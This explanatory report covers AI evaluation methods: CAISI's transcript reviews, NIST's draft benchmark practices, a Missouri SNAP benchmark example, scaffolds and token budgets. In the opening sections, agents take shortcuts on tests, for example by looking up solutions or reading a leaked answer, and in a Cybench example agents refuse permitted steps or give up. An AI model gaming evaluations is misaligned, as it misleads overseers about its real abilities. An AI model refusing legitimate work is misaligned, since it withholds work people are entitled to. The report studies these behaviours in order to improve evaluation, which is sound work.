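People then checked the output and revised the rubric. CAISI began with reviewers that flagged too much, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but never sees a case the system missed. Disagreements between the reviewers pointed to unclear rules. Some errors came from missing information. The reviewers had trouble telling from a transcript whether the agent had passed, and they mistook legitimate solutions to hacking puzzles for shortcuts. Both problems eased once CAISI gave them the original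 score and the intended solution.

Human reviewers confirmed every successful case that CAISI reported, so false alarms should not have inflated the figures. CAISI acknowledged that it may have missed cases and did not estimate how many, so its percentages are only minimums. The logs came from earlier evaluations, with different models and different numbers of trials on each benchmark, and CAISI warned against using the results to rank models by honesty.

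### Closing loopholes and stating rules

Much of CAISI's advice followed from faults in its own set-up. It advises evaluators to remove files that give away the answer (CAISI had once left a Cybench solution in a configuration file), restore or protect anything the grader relies on, and add tests that the agent cannot see. CAISI also decided to limit internet access during its tests. DeepSeek now restricts internet access in coding tests and removes the software's version history, which can reveal later fixes, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

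The second part of the advice concerned prompt instructions, which CAISI had found to be inconsistent. Its Cybench prompt had never told models not to look up solutions. Its CVE-Bench prompt was too strict and forbade them to seek any information beyond what the evaluator supplied, although a human security researcher would normally inspect the target software's source code. The new CVE-Bench prompt allows that inspection but rules out published analyses of the weakness. Under it, an attempt fails if the agent produces the required effect by some other means. The clearer prompts also reduced false alarms in transcript review.

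CAISI recommended that a prompt include all the rules the evaluator intends to enforce, and no others. A model that follows an unenforced rule is at a disadvantage against one that ignores it, so the benchmark partly measures obedience. A rule that is too strict can hide what a model could do in real use. Evaluators can find and discard the affected trials afterward if violations are rare, or use a second grading model to check each trial and mark violations as failures if they are common.

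CAISI also asked benchmark developers to document which tools and permissions an agent should have. Such documentation would have prevented CAISI's confusion over SWE-bench Verified. It also encouraged evaluators to share transcripts, or at least to explain how they reviewed them.

### A common method for reading transcripts

CAISI returned to the subject in 2026 with a short post, *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, which introduced a joint paper with the UK's AI Security Institute and other evaluators. Hamin was a co-author. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) organizes the practices of several groups into a sequence: define the purpose, organize the logs, read some of them, narrow the question, build a scanner, validate it, and use the results. A scanner is any automatic method for finding a pattern in transcripts, from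 a keyword search to a language model with a rubric.

Their worked example deals with the opposite error, a score that is too low. A model had done unexpectedly badly on Cybench, and when the researchers read some transcripts, they found the agent declining steps as too dangerous or giving up halfway. Searching for words such as "sorry" caught only some of these refusals, because models phrase them in many ways. The researchers then had a language model sort each transcript into four categories, ranging from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal. An evaluator who skipped this check could have mistaken refusal for inability, a serious error in a test for dangerous skills.

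On 400 transcripts, the scanner's labels matched human labels 99% of the time across the four categories. That is probably close to the best case, because a single researcher supplied the human labels and refusals are easier to recognize than a subtle shortcut. It is also unclear which model was the scanner, since one sentence in the description of the test identifies it as GPT-5 and the next gives results for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.

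The paper's advice on validation is stricter than CAISI's practice in 2025. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to check a sample of the transcripts that the scanner did not flag, the only way to estimate how much it misses. Where the judgment is subjective, several people should label the sample without seeing the scanner's answers. Evaluators should repeat the validation whenever they change the scanner's model, and watch for bias, because models sometimes favor outputs that resemble their own. They leave open how large a validation sample should be, how quickly accuracy falls as transcripts get longer, and how much the results vary when a scanner reads the same logs twice.

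Other researchers had taken up the method by July 2026. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) followed the seven steps to check whether models' stated reasoning matches their final answers. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) used scanners to look for flaws in the benchmarks themselves, such as answers the agent could access.

### What CAISI considered unsolved

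CAISI's experience also led to a research agenda of 21 open questions, which Keller, Steed and Bergman set out with CAISI's Applied Systems Team in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*. They started from the view that many evaluations do not specify precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid.

About half of the questions concern validity. Keller and colleagues asked how evaluators can establish that a benchmark measures what it is meant to, how far results carry over to other tasks, and how sensitive scores are to the prompt. They also asked how to detect overlap between test and training data, and whether publishing a benchmark helps or hinders later testing, the dilemma that led CAISI to use private tests. CAISI was already relying on reviewer models, but it still regarded when to trust one AI system to grade or monitor another as an open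 question.

A second group of questions is about interpretation: how to measure and communicate uncertainty, what human or other baselines to use, how to compare several models fairly, and what to report. Keller and colleagues noted that some benchmark results lacked even error bars, as CAISI's own December 2025 table did.

The remaining questions are about the use of AI outside the laboratory, including whether it helps people carry out physical tasks such as biological research, and about how to involve the people AI affects in testing it. CAISI took up the first in its draft on uplift.

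## January 2026: stating a purpose and choosing a benchmark

The draft covers language models and agents built from them. Its nine practices follow an evaluation from planning to publication. The summaries below draw on Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a letter in which researchers discuss the practices by number, and on the International Network's guide, which follows the same order.

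| Practice | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Define evaluation objectives | States what the result is for and what ability it should measure |
| 1.2 Select benchmarks | Chooses tests that fit the objectives and documents what each one measures |
| 2.1 Design the evaluation protocol | Sets prompts, tools, model settings and scoring rules to suit the objectives |
| 2.2 Write the evaluation code | Documents the code and labels its versions |
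| 2.3 Run the evaluation and track results | Tries small runs first, then keeps full logs and a record of the settings |
| 2.4 Debug the evaluation | Looks for bugs, cheating and other faults that distort the score |
| 3.1 Analyze the results statistically | Estimates how uncertain the results are |
| 3.2 Share details and data | Publishes settings and results for single items and, as an emerging practice, transcripts |
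| 3.3 Report qualified claims | Limits the conclusions to what the test supports |

CAISI wrote the draft mainly for tests of capability (what a model can do). It notes that many of the practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness (how well a model maintains its performance when conditions change).

### Which aims suit an automated benchmark

According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI*, CAISI considers automated benchmarks best suited to tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. They work less well for tasks that require subjective judgment, cover a changing subject or involve people.

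Suppose Missouri's benefits agency wants a language model to answer questions about SNAP, the food assistance program. A benchmark can test part of this job well. For example, a test item might ask whether a client should report a cash gift from a relative as income. There are only a few possible answers, and under the policy the gift counts, so a program can grade the reply. A benchmark is a poor way to find out whether a worried applicant would find the reply considerate, because people will disagree about that. It is also a poor way to find out whether the agency's staff make fewer mistakes when they consult the model, because the result depends on the staff too.

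SNAP is an unstable subject for a benchmark. The program is going through its biggest policy changes since the 1990s, according to *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a test of SNAP questions that Vals AI, a model-evaluation company, built with policy experts. Models scored lower on average on questions about recent changes, such as new rules on immigrants' eligibility. Somebody therefore has to keep checking that an answer key for SNAP is up to date. The Box Commons, a group that promotes safety standards for AI agents, complained in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that CAISI had treated an evaluation as a single event and given no advice on when to repeat it.

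### Practice 1.1: what the result is for

Under Practice 1.1, evaluators write down the intended use of the result and the construct before they look for a test. If the Missouri agency wants to choose among several models, a ranking is enough. If it wants to know whether any of them is good enough to launch, it needs a minimum standard, which somebody should set before the scores come in. If it wants to know which subjects to leave to its staff, it needs a separate score for each subject, which takes many more questions.

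The agency also has to decide who will read the answers. The Princeton researchers argue that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to act alone. That is sensible, but a person checking the agent's answers doesn't reliably catch the errors. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 multiple-choice questions each on California's version of SNAP. A control group of 31 worked alone and got 49% right. For every question, the other 94 saw a suggestion from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers fixed at one of ten levels between 53% and 100%.

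Caseworkers answered more accurately with a better chatbot, but the gains were limited. Those with chatbots that were at least 96% accurate got 76% of questions right. A wrong suggestion on an easy question cut caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds. On hard questions, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions still got just 65% right, because they did not always follow them. If Missouri's staff are to use the model, the agency needs to know how often they answer correctly with it. The model's own score is only a rough guide to that, so the agency would have to run a trial with its own staff.

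If residents will use the model directly, the construct could be the ability to give a Missouri resident a correct and complete answer under current state rules, after asking for any facts that affect it. "Knowledge of SNAP" would be too vague. The International Network advises evaluators to say what a definition leaves out (here, perhaps, questions in Spanish) and to measure its components separately. A model may state the rules correctly but fail to ask how many people live in the household, and a single score won't show which component failed.

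A sample question from Vals AI shows that the same answer can be judged differently depending on how the test's purpose is worded. A Missouri resident asks how long leftover benefits stay on the payment card after eligibility ends. Federal rules let a state remove the money after 274 days without account activity, or 274 days after each deposit regardless of activity. Missouri counts from the deposit. The model explained both methods, reported that it could not find out which one Missouri uses because the state keeps its policy memos behind a password, and advised the resident to plan for the stricter rule. This answer falls short if the purpose is to test knowledge of Missouri's rules, but it is a good answer if the purpose is to test whether the model keeps residents from losing money.

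The last decision under Practice 1.1 is whether average, best-case or worst-case behavior matters. Princeton's letter quotes the draft's remark that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior", which CAISI labels an emerging practice. A best-case measure such as pass@3 suits tests for dangerous abilities, but a benefits agency should probably look at the worst case, because five residents who ask the same question all need the right answer. If a model answers that question correctly on 90% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all five get the right answer is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

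Two models with the same average score can also fail in different ways. If a model always gets self-employment income wrong, the agency can send those questions to its staff, but it can do much less about a model that occasionally fails on every kind of question. The Princeton researchers therefore wanted CAISI to make reliability a separate objective. In their study of 14 models, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only marginally.

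Bean et al. and McCaslin et al. had already given much of this advice. CAISI also linked the definition to a use, which papers introducing benchmarks for general research often cannot do.

### Practice 1.2: choosing the test

Evaluators then document what each candidate benchmark measures, and whether it measures the construct directly or serves only as a proxy for it. With a proxy, the International Network advises them to build a case for the connection from use cases and expert knowledge. They should also read some of the test items where they can. The Missouri agency might consider these three candidates:

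| Benchmark | Test items | Relation to the agency's construct | Main weakness here |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | Distant proxy | No state rules and no conversation |
| Gosciak and colleagues' set | 770 multiple-choice questions on California's program | Close proxy | Another state's rules, with the possible answers supplied |
| Public Benefits Bench | 459 open questions from 50 states and two territories, 230 of them in the test set | Mostly direct | Very few questions on Missouri |

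All six models in CAISI's December 2025 table scored between 85.5% and 90.2% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, so MMLU-Pro would do little to help the agency choose a model, and a score of 90% may give it false confidence. On Public Benefits Bench in October 2026, 50 newer models scored between 41% and 77%. No model appears on both lists, so they can't show how closely scores on the two tests are related. But models that are stronger in general don't always seem to do better on SNAP. Claude Opus 5 led the SNAP list at 76.9%, ahead of its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, at 70.6%, and GPT-6 Sol scored about ten points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol.

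General knowledge is not enough to answer these questions. In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino tested models on whether savings affect eligibility for SNAP. At the time, 37 states and the District of Columbia had no asset limit and 13 states did, so the right answer was "maybe", followed by an explanation of which states had a limit. A model that has learned only that SNAP has an asset limit will wrongly tell many people that they don't qualify.

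People also leave out facts when they ask for help. In Vals AI's test, a second model plays the client and answers follow-up questions. Models averaged 28% with neither this conversation nor web search, 33% with web search alone, 53% with the conversation alone, and 58% with both. MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions give the model everything it needs, so they cannot measure how well it asks for missing facts.

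Even a direct test needs checking, as the earlier version of the same benchmark shows. In Vals AI's June 2026 results, conversation and web search each raised the average by about 7 points, from 43%. In the revised benchmark, the gain from conversation was more than five times the gain from search. Claude Opus 4.8's score without either aid fell from 53.1% to 36.6% between the two versions. An agency relying on the June results might well have bought a search tool and left out the follow-up questions.

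The accuracy score is also easy to misread. Vals AI's experts wrote six or seven criteria for a typical question, and a model's accuracy is the share of all the criteria it meets. If a model scores 77%, the share of residents who would get a fully correct answer is probably lower, because one missed criterion can spoil an answer. Vals AI itself misread the score in June, when it wrote that the best model gave correct answers 71.7% of the time.

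Another model grades the answers. On 124 criteria from 20 answers, it agreed with human experts 80.6% of the time, and when they disagreed it was usually stricter, so scores may be a few points too low. But all 20 answers came from GPT 5.5, so the check provides little evidence about whether the grader treats other models the same way.

Difficulty matters because a test that every model passes, or every model fails, cannot show which is better. Evaluators also need a baseline to know whether a score is good. Nava, the company whose chatbot inspired the Los Angeles experiment, built a model that got 85% of the study's questions right, while unaided caseworkers got 49%. The caseworkers' score is a poor baseline for everyday work because Gosciak and colleagues had asked them not to look anything up, and had taken the questions from common errors in real cases, which made the set harder than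 an ordinary day's work. The baseline for Missouri should be the score its own staff get when they can use their manuals.

The most obvious problem with Public Benefits Bench for a single state is that it is too small. Its 230 test questions cover 42 states, or about five or six each. That can be enough for comparing national averages, but Missouri can learn almost nothing from five questions about how well a model handles its rules. Some subjects also have few questions, with only six on overpayments and fraud. Evaluators can use a power analysis to calculate how many questions a test needs to detect a given difference. With the usual statistical thresholds, distinguishing a model that gets 70% right from one that gets 75% takes about 1,250 questions per model if the two answer different questions, and often fewer if they answer the same ones.

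Cost limits that number. Claude Opus 5 cost $3.95 per question, so a single run through the 230 questions costs about $900, not counting the simulated client and the grader. MiMo V2.6 Flash cost three cents per question and scored 67.6%, nine points lower. Opus 5 also worked for 30 minutes on each question, longer than most residents would wait for a reply. The agency could rerun the test with a time limit it would accept in practice, though this might change the ranking.

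The agency should also check whether the questions could have been in a model's training data. Gosciak and colleagues plan to release their questions. Vals AI describes its benchmark as proprietary, which makes contamination less likely but prevents the agency from reading every question. The agency would then probably use Public Benefits Bench to draw up a shortlist and ask its own policy staff to write questions about Missouri for the final choice.

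### The objection from civil rights groups

On 31 March 2026, the last day for comments, 18 civil society organizations argued that the most consequential mistakes in an evaluation happen in these first two practices. They included the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Center for Democracy and Technology and UnidosUS. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) bases their case on the Alliance's own evaluation of whether several language models create or amplify racial bias and steering when they recommend houses to buyers. Steering means directing people toward or away from neighborhoods because of their race.

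The groups concluded that if nobody names the harm that matters at the start, an evaluator can carry out every later step well and still miss it. They wrote that existing housing benchmarks were not designed to detect steering. They asked CAISI to change Practice 1.1 so that objectives for high-stakes systems include tests for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means answering the same request differently depending on a person's race, religion or other protected trait. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral leads to worse outcomes for a protected group. Under Practice 1.2, evaluators would have to document whether a benchmark can detect such differences.

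In the Alliance's housing evaluation, staff who read the raw results found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed. They also worried that the provider might withdraw the grading model, which would break the evaluation. The groups wanted evaluators to combine benchmarks with human review, red-teaming and field tests, and to bring in legal and compliance staff when they set objectives.

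The letter gives no results from the housing evaluation, so it can't show how often models steered buyers or how much a different objective would have changed the findings. The claim about where the worst mistakes happen is based on the Alliance's judgment of one project. It is still plausible, because a reviewer can find a bug in the grader by reading transcripts, but transcripts from a test of SNAP rules won't reveal that a model gives immigrants worse answers if all the questions came from the same imaginary client.

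CAISI can answer that the draft is about capabilities, and that an agency can make measuring discrimination its objective under Practice 1.1 and then follow the other eight practices. Some of the groups' requests, such as "mandatory" assessment of discriminatory outputs wherever civil rights law applies, also go beyond what a voluntary document can do.

The defense is weaker for systems like the one in Missouri. If a model gives correct answers to one group of residents and wrong answers to another, it is less capable for the second group, and an evaluator can measure this by breaking down the ordinary accuracy score by group. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) describes an automated test of this kind, with 100 questions about eligibility for government benefits. The test compares how often a model tells people they are eligible when their writing suggests different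 social groups.

Such a test has to allow for personal traits that should change the answer. In one of Gosciak and colleagues' questions, a client wants to deduct travel to a medical appointment. The deduction is valid for an older client on Social Security but not for a younger adult without a disability. A benchmark that counted every difference between groups as discrimination would penalize a model for applying the rules correctly. Evaluators have to decide in advance which traits should affect which answers, and a paragraph of advice on this would fit within CAISI's stated scope.

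The political setting makes such an addition less likely. In its Action Plan, the White House also told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework, as NIST (2026) noted in its March slides. The groups based their case on civil rights law, an argument the agency may find easier to accept.

Commenters found more than discrimination missing from Practice 1.1. The Box Commons asked for a separate objective for behavioral safety, such as whether an agent hands a user in crisis over to a person. Behavioral safety is harder to fit into a capability benchmark, because a model that can recognize a crisis may still fail to act on it.

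### TEVV-Athlon: assessments that organizations build themselves

On 7 August 2026 NIST released another draft, AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which starts with an organization's needs and has the organization build its own assessment. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework covers all kinds of AI, from statistical models to agents. The comment period ran until 6 October.

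*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists four stages in the method. An organization states its objectives (articulate and organize), decides what to measure and how (define and construct), runs the tests (apply and measure), and interprets the results with a decision in mind (synthesize and interrogate). The product is a "TEVV-Athlon", a set of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks" tied to the concepts the organization wants to measure.

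The opening stage resembles Practice 1.1, but the two drafts differ after that. An evaluator who follows AI 800-2 looks for a benchmark that fits the objective. Under AI 200-2, the Missouri agency could use a benchmark for one part of its assessment, a trial with its own caseworkers for another and a review of real conversations for a third. NIST recommends combining several methods and testing in the real world, according to Marks, who advises organizations on risk and compliance. It also warns of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim for it. A vendor that knows which SNAP benchmark agencies use can tune its model to that benchmark without improving the answers residents get.

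This approach meets the civil rights groups' request for several methods better than AI 800-2 does, but it doesn't address their main complaint. NIST doesn't prescribe a standard list of tests, so an organization that doesn't think of discrimination when it writes its objectives can complete all four stages without testing for it. Marks regards this flexibility as the point of the framework and expects pressure from auditors and executives to turn the framework into a checklist.

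A custom assessment also takes staff time and expertise, and NIST recommended automated benchmarks in January for organizations short of both. Missouri's results would be hard to compare with those of a neighboring state that built a different assessment. If both states ran the same benchmark under the same protocol, they could at least compare models, and each could then add questions about its own rules.

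## January 2026: prompts, scaffolds, sampling settings and code

Two states that run the same benchmark on the same model can get different scores, because benchmark authors often leave the tester to write the prompt, choose the scaffold and decide how long an agent may work. Each choice affects how many tasks the model completes. Practices 2.1 to 2.4 of the draft cover these choices, the code that carries them out, and the search for errors once a test is running.

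### Four design principles

According to the letter from Princeton University, Practice 2.1 gives evaluators four principles for designing a protocol: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimization. Smith reported that CAISI regards such principles as still emerging.

A protocol is comparable if a difference between two scores reflects the models rather than the testing method. It has external validity if the test resembles real use. For example, an agency whose residents type short, vague questions on their phones should test a model on short, vague questions. Cost control means balancing thoroughness against money and staff time. Performance optimization matters most when the evaluator wants to know what a model could do for a determined and well-funded user.

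The principles conflict even in simple tests. Suppose an evaluator gives two models the same 200 questions and one prompt, which asks for the answer on the last line. Model A complies. Model B gives its answer before its explanation, so the grader reads the wrong line and marks 20 correct answers wrong, lowering B's score by 10 percentage points. The evaluator can rewrite the prompt for B, but A might also have gained from a prompt written for it. Tuning the prompt for both models takes more work, and the effort is hard to keep equal. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) notes, for example, that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adapting scaffolds to two of the models in its study of how long a task AI agents can complete, and did lighter work on the others.

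The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced the same conflict in its hacking tests. It used a simple scaffold and capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI acknowledges that both choices understate what models can do, but without the cap the models succeeded so often that it could not calculate their time horizons. The cap let AISI compare one model with the next. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a set success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs for the task.

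Testing every model under the same tight token limit also made progress look slower than it was. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend for the past year's models was about 60% steeper under the larger budget. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets.

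### Grading and generation in the international guide

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science offers a partial solution to these conflicts. CAISI hosted the network in San Diego in December 2025, and two weeks after the draft came out, the network published a list of points its members agreed on. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the list reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including the draft. The July guide went further and separated comparability into two parts.

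The first part is grading, where evaluators should always apply the same criteria, rubrics and graders to every model. The second is generation, which covers the prompts and settings a model uses to produce its answers. How uniform these should be depends on the purpose. An evaluator who wants to know whether one prompt suits some models better than others should hold everything constant. An evaluator who wants to know what each model is capable of may give each one its own prompt, because failure under an unsuitable prompt is weak evidence of a model's ability. In the example above, B would get its own prompt, and the same grader would score both models' answers.

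This is a sensible default, though a shared grader may still be harsher on some models than on others. The network asks evaluators to check graders for bias and suggests using several grading models and measuring how often they agree.

The guide is also more specific about tuning. An evaluator who rewrites a prompt twenty times and reports the best score on the same questions has partly fitted the prompt to those questions. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field, and recommends three separate sets of test items:

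- an exploratory set of about two to five items, for trying things out by hand
- a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20% to 30%, which nobody looks at until the tuning is over

On a 200-task benchmark, that might mean 4, 150 and 46 tasks. A score of 50% on 46 tasks has a 95% confidence interval of about 14 points either way, which is too wide to separate most leading models. The network says the percentages are a rule of thumb and the number of items in each set matters more. For a benchmark this small, it is probably better to tune on a different set of similar tasks and keep all 200 for the final test.

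Agents are outside the guide's scope, although many of its practices apply to them. For advice on scaffolds and sandboxes, it refers readers to other documents, starting with the draft. The Box Commons criticized other parts of the draft but called its coverage of agents "thorough and timely".

### Which settings to record

Evaluators should document their settings and, when they tuned them, what they changed, why, and what effect it had. The list below combines the agent settings in the network's guide with those that The Box Commons and the Princeton researchers found in the draft.

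| Setting | How it can move a score |
|---|---|
| Prompt and answer format | Unclear instructions turn correct work into failures, and worked examples help some models more than others |
| Tools | A missing tool makes some tasks impossible, and too many tools can confuse the model |
| Scaffold | It determines what the model sees of its earlier steps and whether it gets a second try after an error |
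| Temperature and similar parameters | More random outputs vary more from trial to trial, which can help a best-of-several score and hurt consistency |
| Reasoning effort | More effort usually raises scores, especially in advanced mathematics, and costs more |
| Provider and model version | Some providers serve a compressed copy of a model or let it read less text at once |
| Safeguards | Refusals lower the score on tests of dangerous skills |
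| Token, time and cost budgets | A tight limit cuts off the longest attempts first |
| Stopping conditions | Each extra submission gives the model another chance |
| Grader | A strict match fails correct answers, and a lenient grader passes wrong ones |
| Number of trials and how to combine them | Credit for any success gives a higher score than an average |

STREAM, the 2025 reporting standard, already included much of this, but only for chemical and biological tests. Agent testing was further behind. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote that evaluators rarely disclose the scaffold (the "harness" of the title) and almost never hold it constant when they compare models.

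### How much the scaffold matters

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairs to large software projects, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. That gain is about twice the 4.9-point spread among six leading models under the standard scaffold. Adding a single search tool raised several models' scores by about two points, enough to reverse the order of Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax 2.5. Removing tools can also help, as in another of their cases, where an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% when its developers cut its tools from 15 to 2.

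Many of these figures come from companies and leaderboards, which may also have used different budgets or prompts. In a controlled test, Starace gave five models three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, with three attempts at each question. One scaffold was a plain loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Another made the model write a plan and carry it out, and the third split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater.

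The largest gap between scaffolds was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from a structured scaffold on those questions. For GPT-5.5 the gap was 6 points. The plain loop had a web browser where the other scaffolds had a search tool, so the 28-point gap partly reflects the difference in tools. The 28-point figure also excludes trials that a software defect interrupted. Counting those trials as failures reduces the gap to 14 points.

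Two later tests of coding agents found much smaller effects from scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models with downloadable weights on 642 tasks under three scaffolds. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in whether a trial succeeded, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. The scaffold had a clearer effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under one scaffold and 2.6 million under another, which cut off any command after 30 seconds. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a test of work on the software that runs AI models, found a small advantage for a shared scaffold over the model developers' own. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each scored 75.5% with the shared scaffold, compared with 73.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and 69.8% for Opus 5 in Claude Code. With 53 tasks and three runs each, the smaller difference,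 for GPT-5.6 Sol, may be due to chance.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The 0.3% share of the variation should be compared with the 2.7% explained by the choice of model. Both are small because the outcome of a single trial depends mostly on the task. One of the three models, Inkling, still scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower under one scaffold than under the other two, which is more than the spread among the six leading models in Zhang and colleagues' example. Coding scaffolds have probably also become more alike, since a capable model can do most of the work with a command line. A scaffold can make more difference on a test that needs web browsing.

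How much a change of scaffold alters the ranking of models depends heavily on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings agreed when the same models did the same tasks under different scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing, though the second figure is very uncertain (95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58). Scaffolds often changed which tasks an agent solved while leaving the average about the same, so an evaluator who compares only total scores can miss the effect.

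### Budgets and stopping conditions

An agent's token use grows quickly because the scaffold usually resends the whole history to the model at every step. Forty steps with an average history of 25,000 tokens use a million tokens, even if the model writes little. A token limit that seems generous may therefore end an attempt before the agent finishes.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) measured how much models gain from raising such limits. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with limits far above the usual ones. When the history became too long, the model summarized it and continued. This table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the one evaluators typically use, or above the top of the range where budgets vary.

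| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
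| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. Tokens still matter on software tasks, despite the small gains there. AISI's summary of the research reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Most of that gain comes below the largest budgets that evaluators already use, so an evaluator who stops at 1 million would miss it. On HealthBench, however, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens.

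Each further gain takes more tokens than the last. In AISI's hacking tests, every doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. At that rate, going from 50 million to 100 million tokens would help about as much as going from 2.5 million to 5 million, but would use twenty times as many additional tokens.

Limits on money or time produce different comparisons from limits on tokens. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) gave every model the same dollar budget per task. This accounts for differences in price but leaves expensive models with few tokens. Claude Fable 5 was among the models that gained most when the budget rose. Beyond a certain point, models stopped using the extra money, and at $50 they spent an average of 64.7% of the budget. Dollar limits suit buyers but are less suitable for testing dangerous abilities, because prices fall and a model that looks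 weak at $10 per task today may be cheap next year.

Evaluators also have to decide what happens when an agent reaches its limit. *TML-Bench* (2026), in which agents build prediction models under limits of 4, 10 or 20 minutes, records a timeout for a late agent even if it has already written an answer file. *GateTruth* (2026), on chip-design benchmarks, grades whatever the agent has finished when its budget runs out, which rewards an agent that saves a rough answer early and then improves it. *GateTruth* also checks the budget only between steps, so one long model call can exceed it. Two evaluators who both report a limit of "one million tokens" may therefore have allowed different amounts of work.

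The number of submissions allowed also affects scores. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and counted the best one. This raised scores over the first submission by between 6 points (FrontierMath) and 17 points (Humanity's Last Exam). On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the scaffold told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9 when it did not. Counting the best of many answers is realistic for an intruder, who can see whether an attack has worked, but a resident who asks about food assistance has no such signal and usually acts on a single answer. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

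### A settings record for a 200-task benchmark

Suppose an evaluator compares two models on 200 software repair tasks. A record that would let someone else repeat the test might look like this:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | All 200 tasks, version 1.2.0 |
| Models | A and B, exact dated versions, through their developers' own services |
| Prompt | Version 3, identical for both models |
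| Scaffold and tools | Plain loop, version 2.1, with one command-line tool; each command may run for 5 minutes |
| Long histories | The model summarizes earlier steps at 130,000 tokens |
| Internet access | None |
| Temperature and reasoning effort | Provider's default; "high" |
| Safeguards | On |
| Token budget | 500,000 per trial, counting input, output and reasoning; the scaffold checks it before each model call and does not tell the model about it |
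| Time and cost limits | 2 hours per trial; no dollar limit |
| Stopping conditions | One submission, or a limit reached; unfinished work fails |
| Grader | Hidden tests, all of which must pass |
| Trials | One per task |
| Code | Exact identifier of the evaluation code, with the version of every package |

The first column of results below uses this record. For the second, the evaluator changes one line and allows 5 million tokens.

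| | Result at 500,000 tokens | Solved at 5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96 solved, 92 wrong, 12 out of tokens | 104 (52%) |
| Model B | 70 solved, 34 wrong, 96 out of tokens | 126 (63%) |

At 500,000 tokens A leads by 48% to 35%. A submits quickly, so only 12 of its trials hit the limit. B reads more files and runs more tests before it submits, and it runs out of tokens on 96 tasks. With the larger budget, A solves 8 of its 12 unfinished tasks and B solves 56 of its 96, so B leads by 11 points. Both leads are larger than chance alone would usually produce on 200 tasks.

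Setting the budget in dollars can reverse the order again. If A costs $1 per million tokens and B costs $10, a limit of $5 per task gives A 5 million tokens and B only 500,000. A would then solve 104 tasks and B 70. All three comparisons are accurate, and the right one depends on whether the evaluator wants to know which model is better value, which is faster at small jobs, or which can repair more software regardless of cost.

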